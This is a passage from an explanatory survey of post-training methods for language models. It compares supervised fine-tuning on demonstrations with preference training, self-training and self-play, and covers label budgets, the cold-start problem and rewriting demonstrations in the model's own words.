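| Helpfulness | The best-rated answers in a public collection | The best-rated answer to a prompt against the worst-rated | Win rate against reference answers from HH-RLHF |
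| Instruction following | Public data from the Tülu 3 project | Public data from the same project | Accuracy on IFEval, a test of precise instructions |
| Grade-school math | Correct solutions by GPT-4o | Solutions by a fine-tuned Llama model, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

GPT-4o judged the win rates over 500 prompts per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about two points either way.

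The main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and the team repeated the experiments on smaller models from both families. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 labels, and each demonstration or comparison counted as one label. At each budget, the team used 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the labels for demonstrations and the rest for comparisons. They trained on the demonstrations with SFT, then on the comparisons with DPO. The project took more than 1,000 training runs.

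With fewer than about 1,000 labels, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, performance generally rose with the share used for comparisons, as long as some of the budget still went to demonstrations. The same pattern appeared with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

On summarization, helpfulness and math, 5,000 labels with a 25 percent SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75 percent share. The larger set had more of both kinds of label, with 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons against the smaller set's 1,250 and 3,750. In math, the extra demonstrations may have helped little partly because they repeated problems. GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems, so 15,000 demonstrations would have to include multiple solutions to the same problem.

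This fourfold saving is relative to a badly divided budget, not to SFT. In math, Raghavendra and colleagues report that even the best split improved only modestly on spending the whole budget on SFT demonstrations.

### The cold-start problem

Even if comparisons are worth more than demonstrations at large budgets, spending the whole budget on comparisons can work poorly. Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, meaning pretrained models with no fine-tuning. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually got better at summarization and instruction following, but made only modest progress in math. The same base models improved steadily with more data when trained with SFT. The researchers call DPO's poor performance on base models the cold-start problem.

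In math, it comes about in the following way:

1. The base model often answers a word problem with a bare number or phrase, even when its instructions ask for numbered steps.
2. The comparisons pair two step-by-step solutions by another model. The base model would rarely write anything like either of them.
3. Making the loser less probable lowers the DPO loss exactly as much as making the winner more probable by the same factor. The model can therefore learn to rank the pair without learning to write like the winner.
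4. DPO also measures each change relative to the base model, so a large change of style counts as a large departure from the reference. Raghavendra and colleagues see this penalty as the likely cause of the failure.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers read answers to 50 random GSM8K test problems. They marked whether the final answer was right, whether the answer contained any multistep reasoning, and whether it followed the required format exactly. They did not check whether the reasoning was correct. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the base model produced more reasoning, but it did not reliably follow the format, and its accuracy barely improved.

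One of the problems asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The answers show what each kind of training did:

| Training of the Llama 8B model | Average length over 50 answers, in characters | Answer to the boots problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
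| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | Repeats "38 + 0" line after line and never finishes |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

Solutions in the training data averaged 457 characters. When trained only on comparisons, the model wrote longer answers that made no progress toward a solution. Training on a thousand demonstrations brought its answers close to the right length and form.

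With a total of 10,000 labels, the team tried SFT shares of 10, 1 and 0 percent on math and instruction following. They report that using less than 10 percent of the budget for SFT improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20 percent. Instruction following improved more gradually. After SFT, the model already writes in numbered steps. It also serves as the reference for DPO, so writing that way no longer counts as a departure from the reference. Raghavendra's blog post about this work, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, similarly explains that the model can use the weaker signal from comparisons to improve its accuracy because it no longer has to learn the style from them.

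Lowering $\beta$ below 0.1, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, improved the base model's math only slightly with either 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons. The penalty probably matters, but DPO also does too little to raise the probability of the winning solution.

The label count also omits the 1,000 demonstrations used for SFT on the model that wrote the solutions for the math comparisons. Even the runs with a 0 percent SFT share therefore depended on demonstrations outside their budget. A team starting from nothing would need to get those demonstrations first or find another source of solutions worth comparing.

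### How exact the split has to be

Wang and colleagues asked how much a team loses by missing the best split. They define a near-optimal region, which contains every split that performs almost as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] \;:\; P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the budget spent on SFT, $P(r)$ is the performance of a given model at a given budget with that split, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best split scores 80, a tolerance of 10 percent includes every split that scores at least 72.

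The experiments used the same four tasks and the same five shares, with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. The scoring differed in part, as Wang and colleagues scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text and used a reward model to score helpfulness. They measured the region's width as the distance between the lowest and highest acceptable shares, averaged over budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 labels. At a tolerance of 10 percent, the region covered 55 to 75 percent of all possible splits on most tasks. A finer grid of nine shares, tried on math and summarization, gave similar results.

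Most of these runs used DPO, but the team also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the model writes several answers to each prompt (four here), and a program or reward model scores them. Training makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. Each answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer out of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt, so GRPO also has a cold-start problem. The near-optimal regions behaved much as they had with DPO but were somewhat noisier.

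The invented baseline curve used earlier to explain label-saving ratios shows how such wide regions fit with a fourfold saving. On that curve, the best split of 20,000 labels wins 70.6 percent of the time and the best split of 5,000 wins 66.2 percent. Suppose a bad split of 20,000 labels does only as well as the best split of 5,000. It wastes three quarters of the labels, yet its win rate is just 6 percent below the best, so it falls inside the near-optimal region at a tolerance of 10 percent. The table shows how many labels each tolerance can hide:

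| Tolerance | Lowest win rate accepted | Labels that reach it with the best split | Factor by which the other labels can go to waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.6% | 20,000 | 1 |
| 2% | 69.2% | 12,500 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 67.0% | 6,400 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 63.5% | 2,300 | 8.6 |

The wide regions mean that a team that has already paid for its labels will lose little performance by choosing a mediocre split. The last column matters more to a team still deciding how many labels to buy, because a 10 percent loss in performance there corresponds to an almost ninefold difference in labeling cost.

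Some regions may also be wide because training raised scores so little, a possibility Wang and colleagues acknowledge. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored about 2.0 before any fine-tuning and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. With a 10 percent tolerance, any score above 2.07 qualifies, so the model nearly qualified with no labels.

They also found that the regions generally widen as models grow, but this is partly because the tolerance is relative. Larger models score higher, so 10 percent of their score is a wider margin. When they instead used a fixed margin based on the smallest model's score, the region for Llama 8B in math shrank to a single split. The main results exclude budgets below 5,000 labels, where the curves were noisy, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that SFT alone does best with fewer than 1,000 labels.

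### Finding a split with a small model

The best single split often changed from one model size to the next. The near-optimal regions carried over more reliably, so Wang and colleagues propose using a small model to choose the split for a large one:

1. Train the smallest model in the family at the full label budget with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5 and 10 percent and note which shares fall within it.
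3. Use the midpoint of that range, or the nearest tested share, for the large model.

In their existing runs with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this procedure picked a split within the larger model's near-optimal region 94.3 percent of the time at a 5 percent tolerance and 97.1 percent at a 10 percent tolerance.

These rates mean little without an alternative, since a wide region is easy to hit by guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore compared splits carried over from the small models with a fixed 50 percent share in three settings:

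| Setting | Small model, 5% tolerance | Fixed 50%, 5% tolerance | Small model, 10% tolerance | Fixed 50%, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, instruction following | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

An even split is a decent guess at the looser tolerance, but it usually fails at the stricter one in two of the three settings. A test on a small model is clearly better there.

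The test's five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 labels each, took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor and cost roughly $2, the same as a single run at 8 billion parameters. However, a team with a budget of 10,000 labels would have to collect 20,000 to find out how to divide it, because the run with a 100 percent SFT share needs 10,000 demonstrations and the run with a 0 percent share needs 10,000 comparisons. The other three runs can reuse these. Wang and colleagues used public datasets, so they did not have to collect these labels. The procedure suits teams that already have plenty of both kinds of label, or can make them cheaply with a model, and want to avoid experimenting on a large model.

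### When one kind of label costs more

With unequal prices, the budget has to be in money instead of labels. Let $N_D$ and $N_C$ be the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, and $c_D$ and $c_C$ their prices. Unless it is best to buy only one kind, the best split is the one at which an extra dollar adds the same performance either way:

$$\frac{1}{c_D}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial N_D} = \frac{1}{c_C}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial N_C}$$

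Dividing a fixed budget takes more than the break-even rule for replacing demonstrations with comparisons, because the value of an additional demonstration or comparison changes as a team buys more of them. In math, the first thousand demonstrations solve the cold-start problem and are worth a high price. Later ones add much less, so if the price of demonstrations rises, the team should spend the rest of its budget on comparisons.

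Raghavendra and colleagues applied their simulated price ratios to the math and instruction-following results for Llama 3.1 8B. Spending heavily on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. At most price ratios, it was better to do some SFT first and then train on comparisons.

In simulations by Wang and colleagues on math and summarization, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. At the highest price ratio, a demonstration cost one cent and a comparison a tenth of a cent, so $10 bought 250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons with a 25 percent SFT share, or 750 and 2,500 with a 75 percent share. Performance differed less between such splits than it did at equal prices. The team excluded the 0 percent share from this analysis because it consistently did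 worse than the others.

The result was very different when a demonstration used less of the budget than a comparison. DPO takes two to three times as much processor time per example as SFT, so Wang and colleagues also ran the math experiment on Llama models with processor time as the budget. A demonstration then uses about half as much of the budget as a comparison. For the 1-billion-parameter model, only one of the tested splits came within 10 percent of the best, and for the 8-billion-parameter model, such splits covered just a quarter of the range. The same ratio would apply if people took twice as long to compare two answers as to write one, which could happen when the answers to a simple request are long but a person could write a short one. In that case a team could not rely on a rough guess at the split.

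Banerjee and colleagues avoided dividing their budgets by using every comparison twice, first for SFT on the winning answers and then for DPO on the full pairs. This provides demonstrations without extra annotation, but they can be no better than the answers people had to choose from. Reusing the data may also hurt performance. In early experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results when the same prompts appeared in both stages, and afterwards they kept the prompts separate.

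### Fixed comparisons and the feedback loop

All the runs in the 2025 experiments and most in the 2026 experiments used comparisons collected in advance. In math, Raghavendra and colleagues built a single set of pairs from one Llama model's solutions and used it for every model they trained, including the Qwen models. Their results therefore concern the type of label and do not test what happens when a model writes new answers and people judge them during training. The GRPO runs did use new answers, but programs and reward models scored them.

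In a real preference loop, the best split could shift toward either comparisons or demonstrations. A base model's own answers are probable under that model, which removes one cause of the cold start. But if nearly all those answers are bad, choosing the better of two teaches the model little, and the loop may need more demonstrations before comparisons help.

### How much SFT should come before feedback

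Later research has studied this starting phase in more detail, mostly in tasks where a program can check the answer. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) analyze the cold start in a simplified mathematical model. The learner makes $T$ decisions and receives a reward only if all of them are right. If it gets each one right with probability $p$, it is rewarded with probability $p^T$. For six decisions, this is 1.6 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 12 percent when $p$ is 0.7 and 53 percent when $p$ is 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore begins with a long period of almost no progress. SFT shortens this period because it corrects each decision separately and so improves $p$ from the start. When the researchers trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on GSM8K without SFT, its reward also stayed near zero initially.

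In the same mathematical model, better pretraining and noisier demonstrations favor devoting more of the budget to reinforcement learning. Larger fine-tuning budgets favor SFT, the reverse of what Raghavendra and colleagues found. But the two budgets measure different things, because Patel and colleagues count only computing and give their learner unlimited free demonstrations.

The practical advice from Jiang and colleagues is consistent with this account. They say SFT is essential when a model can't produce enough good answers for feedback to reinforce. It is harder to say when to stop SFT, but several experiments suggest that it is a mistake to continue until the model scores as high as possible before switching to feedback. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), scores after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning, and the best final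 model was usually not the one that had scored highest after SFT. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models with stronger SFT scores can end up significantly worse than weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning.

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026) attributes the problem to SFT pulling the model too far from its pretrained behavior, which can happen even before ordinary overfitting begins. The paper recommends stopping SFT when the model's answers are most varied, which gave better results after reinforcement learning than stopping when its score was highest. Variety matters because the model learns from differences between answers. When all four answers in a GRPO group get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, and it similarly learns little from a person's choice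 between two nearly identical drafts.

Experiments disagree about how short the SFT stage should be. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided eight passes over about 1,500 training examples between SFT and GRPO. One to three passes of SFT followed by GRPO generally worked best on kinds of problems absent from the training data. On a task about the effects of genetic variants, such schedules reached about 78 percent accuracy on unfamiliar problems, compared with 71 and 68 percent for two models trained with SFT alone. GRPO alone also did worse. More SFT helped on problems like those in training. Each GRPO pass took more computing than an SFT pass, so the comparison somewhat favors GRPO.

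*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that switching from SFT to reinforcement learning too early can limit a model's improvement, with quick gains that then level off. The paper recommends continuing SFT until its gains run out, particularly for performance on unfamiliar tests. However, when SFT on a set of easy problems continued well past that point, the model could not benefit much from reinforcement learning.

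The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. A model trained repeatedly on the same 1,500 examples soon overfits, while a larger dataset slows this. When Fesser and colleagues instead made one pass over 4,000 to 20,000 examples of a protein task, more data improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar problems, although the gains flattened after about half the data.

Most of this research varies how long a model trains on its demonstrations rather than how many demonstrations people must write. The two can partly substitute for each other. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, a few passes over a smaller set typically gave better results than one pass over a larger set with the same amount of compute, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. A team with few demonstrations can therefore often get more from them by training on them repeatedly, until the model's answers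 start to become too similar.

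## Supervised fine-tuning against training on the model's own answers

Demonstrations come from a person or a stronger model, so SFT trains a model on text it would rarely write itself. The alternative is to have the model write answers and train it on the good ones. For math problems, this requires only the correct final answers, not written solutions, and it can beat SFT when each problem has only one written solution. SFT does as well when each problem has many written solutions, or when the model can't yet solve the problems alone. Rewriting the demonstrations in the model's own words also removes much of the difference.

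### Why another writer's answers are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and reinforces each one in proportion to its reward. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT update has the same form, with an odd reward:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

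Here $y^*$ is the written answer, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make an answer more probable. The fraction is the reward. Its numerator is 1 if the sampled answer matches the written one word for word and 0 otherwise, so an equally good answer in different words gets no reward. Its denominator makes the reward larger the less probable the written answer is. If the model would write one of Ines's emails once in a million tries, the reward for matching it is a million. Much of the change to the model may then go toward reproducing her exact wording, although she only wanted to teach it to put the news first.

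The mismatch is concentrated in a few tokens. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers in training sets with models' own answers to the same questions. Most tokens in the two sets had similar probabilities under the model, and the difference came from a small number of very improbable ones. Grammar determines most words regardless of the writer, while style shows in words such as conjunctions and transitions. SFT makes its largest updates on the improbable tokens.

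Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tracked the damage during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, on math solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell during the first few passes over the data, rose above its starting level, then slipped as the model overfitted. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, against 659 for the model's own. After one pass over 5,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the model's answers averaged 9,966 tokens, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, had dropped from 11.7 to 8.5 percent. With the learning rate and number of passes that did best on the test, training on the same 5,000 solutions raised the score to 15.8 percent.

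Demonstrations can also be worth buying because their text is unfamiliar to the model. The survey by Zhao and colleagues separates demonstrations that contain steps the model would not reliably produce from those that mainly reinforce a style or format it can already manage. The first kind can add abilities, while the second mostly changes which of its existing answers the model is likely to give. Ines's emails are of the second kind, since any current model can write a short email with the news first.

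### Filtered self-training

In filtered self-training, the model produces its own demonstrations:

1. Someone collects problems with known final answers, but no written solutions.
2. The model writes several solutions to each problem.
3. A program compares the final answer in each solution with the known one.
4. The solutions that match go into a training set, and the rest go in the bin.
5. SFT trains the model on that set.
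6. The updated model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is an early method for training language models on their own answers. When the model failed on a problem, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint and prompted it for reasoning that led there. ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues (2023), used no hints and sampled many solutions to each problem. On math and programming tasks, it did better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions alone.

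Self-training uses the SFT loss, but its update is that of reinforcement learning with a simpler reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y\in C\}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$C$ is the set of all answers that pass the check. Any correct solution now earns the reward, whatever its wording, and the huge weights on improbable text are gone. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, arrive at this formula by simplifying GRPO. They drop the KL penalty, since there is no learned reward model to over-optimize, and replace GRPO's group-based weights with the plain reward of 1 or 0. What remains is SFT on the model's own correct answers, so training no longer pushes the model away from wrong ones.

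A problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training set either. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 16 attempts, that is 56 percent when $p$ is 5 percent, but only 8 percent when $p$ is 0.5 percent. The training set therefore consists mostly of problems the model could already nearly solve, whereas demonstrations can cover problems of any difficulty.

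### Fresh answers against stale ones

Zhao, Chen and colleagues used the method to teach a model that already solves math problems to give shorter solutions, a task where this limit hardly matters. They kept only correct solutions of at most 3,500 tokens. Across five math tests, the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shrank from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while accuracy went from 59.0 to 59.9 percent. An earlier method that fine-tuned the same model on a fixed set of its own concise solutions shortened the average answer only to 7,892 tokens, and accuracy fell to 55.6 percent.

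To find out why, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. In one run, every training step used solutions the model had just written. In the other, the model wrote solutions to 50 steps' worth of questions, then trained once on that fixed set. It did this seven times, to cover as many questions as 350 steps of the first run. Both runs sampled eight solutions per question and applied the same filter. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, the model trained on fresh solutions quickly learned to answer briefly and kept its accuracy, while the model trained on fixed sets shortened its answers only modestly and became substantially less accurate.

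Both runs trained on the model's own answers and neither used demonstrations, so the experiment measures only the effect of how fresh the answers are and gives no label-saving ratio over SFT on demonstrations. The size of the effect may also be specific to this stripped-down method, which is very sensitive to mismatch between how answers are sampled and the model's own probabilities. When the researchers made the sampling slightly less random than those probabilities, the answers became too short and accuracy dropped or collapsed. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty might lose less accuracy from training on answers that are 50 steps old.

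### One written solution or twenty-three

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) directly compared SFT on written solutions with reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. From each copy, they trained separate models on the same grade-school math problems. SFT used either one written solution per problem or all the solutions in the dataset, which averaged about 23 per problem. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used only the final answers. Each run continued until it stopped improving, so the methods had the same problems but not necessarily the same amount of computing.

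The team scored the models by whether at least one of 1, 8 or 32 attempts at a GSM8K problem was correct. For copies with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the results were as follows:

| | One written solution per problem | About 23 written solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | Reinforcement learning beats SFT and equals SFT followed by reinforcement learning | SFT followed by reinforcement learning is best |
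| 8 or 32 attempts | All three are about equal | SFT alone is best |

If a final answer counts as one label, these results bound the label-saving ratio of reinforcement learning over SFT. With one attempt, reinforcement learning did better than SFT on one solution per problem and about as well as SFT on 23. The ratio is therefore above 1 and at most about 23, but it can't be narrowed further without runs in between. With 8 or 32 attempts, the ratio is about 1. The saving in human effort could be smaller or larger than either figure, because a final answer is quick to write down but someone has to solve the problem first, unless a textbook already gives the answer.

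The number of attempts matters because 23 solutions show the model several ways to solve a problem, and one of them may work where its usual method fails. Reinforcement learning reinforces the methods the model has already found. When it followed SFT, it raised the score with one attempt but slightly lowered the score with 32 attempts.

On the harder competition problems in MATH, reinforcement learning no longer beat even SFT with one solution per problem. A model four times the size started with a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining brought reinforcement learning level with SFT. Any saving in written solutions therefore depended on pretraining the model on enough mathematics. Reinforcement learning was also less reliable with little pretraining. At 4 to 10 billion tokens, some runs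 produced no improvement, and the reported scores at those levels exclude them.

On six tests unrelated to math, however, both versions of SFT lowered the model's average score by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

### More demonstrations, and SFT without the bugs

SFT can do better than training on the model's own answers when its demonstrations come from a stronger model. In experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, reinforcement learning on 20,000 math problems with known answers reached 13.2 percent on the 2024 AIME and 8.5 percent on the 2025 AIME. SFT on 5,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 reached 15.8 and 15.2 percent. The long solutions contained approaches that the smaller model was unlikely to find on its own. Reinforcement learning did better on a tool-calling task, where only the exact call counts and long deliberation doesn't help. It scored 77.1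 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for SFT, but it used 5,000 problems while SFT used 500 demonstrations.

The team then increased the math SFT set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, which raised AIME accuracy from 15 to about 24 percent. Combining SFT with reinforcement learning brought it to 33 percent. Quadrupling the demonstrations closed about half of the 18-point gap between the small SFT run and the combined method. The other nine points are the gain from adding training on the model's own answers. Because the combined method also used demonstrations, the comparison doesn't show whether such training could replace them. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so nine points is about three problems.

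Software bugs have also weakened SFT baselines in this field. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced one to DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up their contributions before updating the model. Under certain settings DeepSpeed counted only the first piece, so many demonstrations had no effect. A second bug, in how programs averaged the loss over answers of different lengths, did less harm. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0 percent.

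If an SFT baseline is trained on only part of its demonstrations, it will seem to need more labels than it does. Several methods that blend SFT with reinforcement learning appeared better than SFT because they were compared with such baselines. On math tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, corrected SFT averaged 52.2 percent, while the best reported score for a blended method was 53.2. Corrected SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning reached 57.0. With Llama 3.1 8B, which was pretrained on much less math, corrected SFT alone scored 33.9 percent and the best blended method scored 21.5. Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran their SFT with LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected programs, so their SFT scores may be too low too.

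### Rewriting demonstrations in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording is what makes demonstrations inefficient, one remedy is to change the wording and keep the content. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, define the ideal training set for this purpose:

$$p_C(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y \in C\}$$

Here $p$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $C$ now contains the answers that are equivalent to the expert's. Of all the distributions that produce only such answers, $p_C$ has the smallest KL divergence from the model. Filtered self-training draws from it directly, by sampling until something passes. For problems the model almost never solves, Karan and colleagues work toward it from the expert's solution:

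1. The model drafts a first block of text with the expert's solution in view.
2. A program cuts the draft at a random point, and the model writes a new continuation in its own words, still looking at the solution.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that favor text the model would be likely to write without the solution in view.
4. After ten rounds of this, the draft grows by another block.

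Under the paper's cost formula, producing an answer of the maximum length requires generating well over 100,000 tokens, but people don't have to write or judge anything more.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive procedure called hinted decoding. The model computes two sets of probabilities for each token, one with the reference answer in view and one without. When the hinted probabilities clearly favor one token, the model uses them to choose it. When they are spread out, often because the choice is a matter of style, the unhinted probabilities get more weight. The model then states its final answer without the hint, so faulty reasoning tends to end in a wrong answer that a filter can catch. Much like the hints in STaR, the procedure applies only to problems the model got wrong on its own. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) goes further by training the rewriter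 itself, and it uses the expert's answer whenever a rewrite fails its check.

The next table compares plain SFT with self-distillation, which trains on the model's own answers, and with SFT on rewritten demonstrations. In self-distillation, the model answers without being given the expert's answer, and training moves its probabilities toward those it would produce if given that answer. The last row comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, and the others come from Karan and colleagues.

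| Task and model | Before training | Plain SFT | Own answers | SFT on rewritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% (self-distillation) | 66.0% |
| Harder MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5% | 24.3% | 45.7% (GRPO) | 49.5% |
| Medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 44.8% | 46.6% (self-distillation) | 45.8% |
| Competition math, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 30.1% | 34.5% (DPO) | 36.6% |

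In both math experiments, plain SFT made the model worse, while SFT with rewriting scored higher than the other method. On the medical questions, plain SFT trailed the other method by 1.8 points, and rewriting recovered about half of that, but the difference is too small to mean much with 1,000 test questions. In chemistry, plain SFT did not trail the other method.

The 21-point gap in the second row calls for some caution. Four of the seven models in that experiment, including the untrained one, scored lower on MATH-500, which includes easy problems, than on the harder MATH problems. The model trained with GRPO scored 31.3 percent on MATH-500 and 45.7 percent on the harder problems. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the format of the answers, must have affected these scores.

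Hinted decoding has a smaller but better-documented lead. DPO and filtered self-training each had 16 attempts per problem to learn from, and filtered self-training reached 34.2 percent, barely above the untrained model. Hinted decoding's lead of about two points came from problems on which the model needed help, so the demonstrations contributed something the model could not easily find alone. Hinted decoding with SFT took about 140 hours of processor time, compared with 33 for plain SFT and nearly 200 for the two methods with 16 attempts. Keeping the text unchanged and only giving less weight to ill-fitting tokens took even less processor time, but two methods that did this scored 30.2 and 31.0 percent, below the untrained model. The comparison included only offline preference methods, so it doesn't show how hinted decoding would perform against reinforcement learning on fresh answers.

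Rewriting uses the same demonstrations as plain SFT, so its gains require more computation but no extra human labels. The gains are also specific to the model the demonstrations were rewritten for. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on chemistry solutions rewritten for Olmo, another open model, Qwen did much worse than every baseline.

### When judging is easier than writing

The benefit of training on a model's own answers is harder to explain when a reward model judges them. The reward model learns what people want only from the comparisons, and the model's new answers add no information about that. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that using a reward model can only lose information. Yet the strongest results tend to come from this indirect method rather than from training directly on the comparisons. Of the explanations they tested,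 the best supported was that learning to judge answers well is easier than learning to write good ones.

The argument's premise is that a fairly simple rule can tell good answers from bad ones, so a modest number of comparisons is enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that are best under some simple rule, which are far fewer than all possible policies. Suppose there are $2^{1000}$ possible policies but only $2^{20}$ possible rules, each with one best policy. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so identifying a policy directly takes at least 1,000 comparisons, while identifying a rule takes at least 20. Finding the best policy for that rule then takes computation but no more labels.

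This works only if the model is past the cold start and the rule for judging answers is simpler than the policy for writing them. If the task is to reply yes or no, writing is as easy as judging, so learning to judge first has no advantage. It also doesn't help when a good answer is one that closely matches a particular hidden text, because a model that had learned to judge the match could simply write the text. If the argument is right, training directly on the comparisons should do just as well in such cases.

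"Easier" here means easier for a model to learn, not quicker for a person. The baseline is offline training on the same comparisons, not SFT. A demonstration carries far more than one bit, so the argument doesn't establish how many comparisons can replace one demonstration. It does suggest looking for savings in tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. Math problems with known answers are the extreme case because the judge needs no training.

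### Checkable answers and human preferences

One known final answer can check any number of solutions in every round of training, so it supports much more training than a human preference does. Ines's choice between two drafts doesn't establish which of the next two is better, so either she judges again or a reward model judges for her. Using a reward model brings back the risk of over-optimization and the need for the KL penalty that Zhao, Chen and colleagues could drop. Filtering is also harder with preferences, because it requires a standard of what is good enough, and a comparison only shows which email she prefers, even if both are bad.

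The label counts from math therefore don't transfer to tasks like hers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also warn that their results don't show that SFT could replace preference training for matters of human values. The problem with unfamiliar wording should transfer, since it comes from the SFT loss and not from how anyone checks the answers.

The medical questions have open-ended answers, which a language model graded. Plain SFT taught the model almost as much medicine as the other methods did, but the model forgot far more. Its average over five tests of general knowledge, science and math fell from 59.7 to 35.3 percent, while it fell only to 50.1 with self-distillation and 51.6 with SFT on rewritten demonstrations. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also used medical questions, with a language model as the judge during training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 67.5 to 76.8, and adding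 written demonstrations raised it further, to 81.3.

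## Turning a few written answers into many comparisons

Filtered self-training needs a way to check the model's answers, and an email has no final answer to check. Self-play fine-tuning avoids this by assuming that a written answer is always better than the model's own. It compares each of the model's drafts with the written answer to the same prompt, so nobody has to judge the drafts. In tests with seven demonstrations per author, one such method clearly beat SFT. Reports of large data savings on bigger datasets are less convincing, because the model in the main experiments had already trained on all the demonstrations.

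### Self-play fine-tuning

The method called SPIN comes from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT and uses the same demonstrations again:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the SFT set.
2. Each written answer becomes the winner of a pair, and the model's answer to the same prompt becomes the loser.
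3. Training updates the model on these pairs.
4. The updated model answers the prompts again, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is

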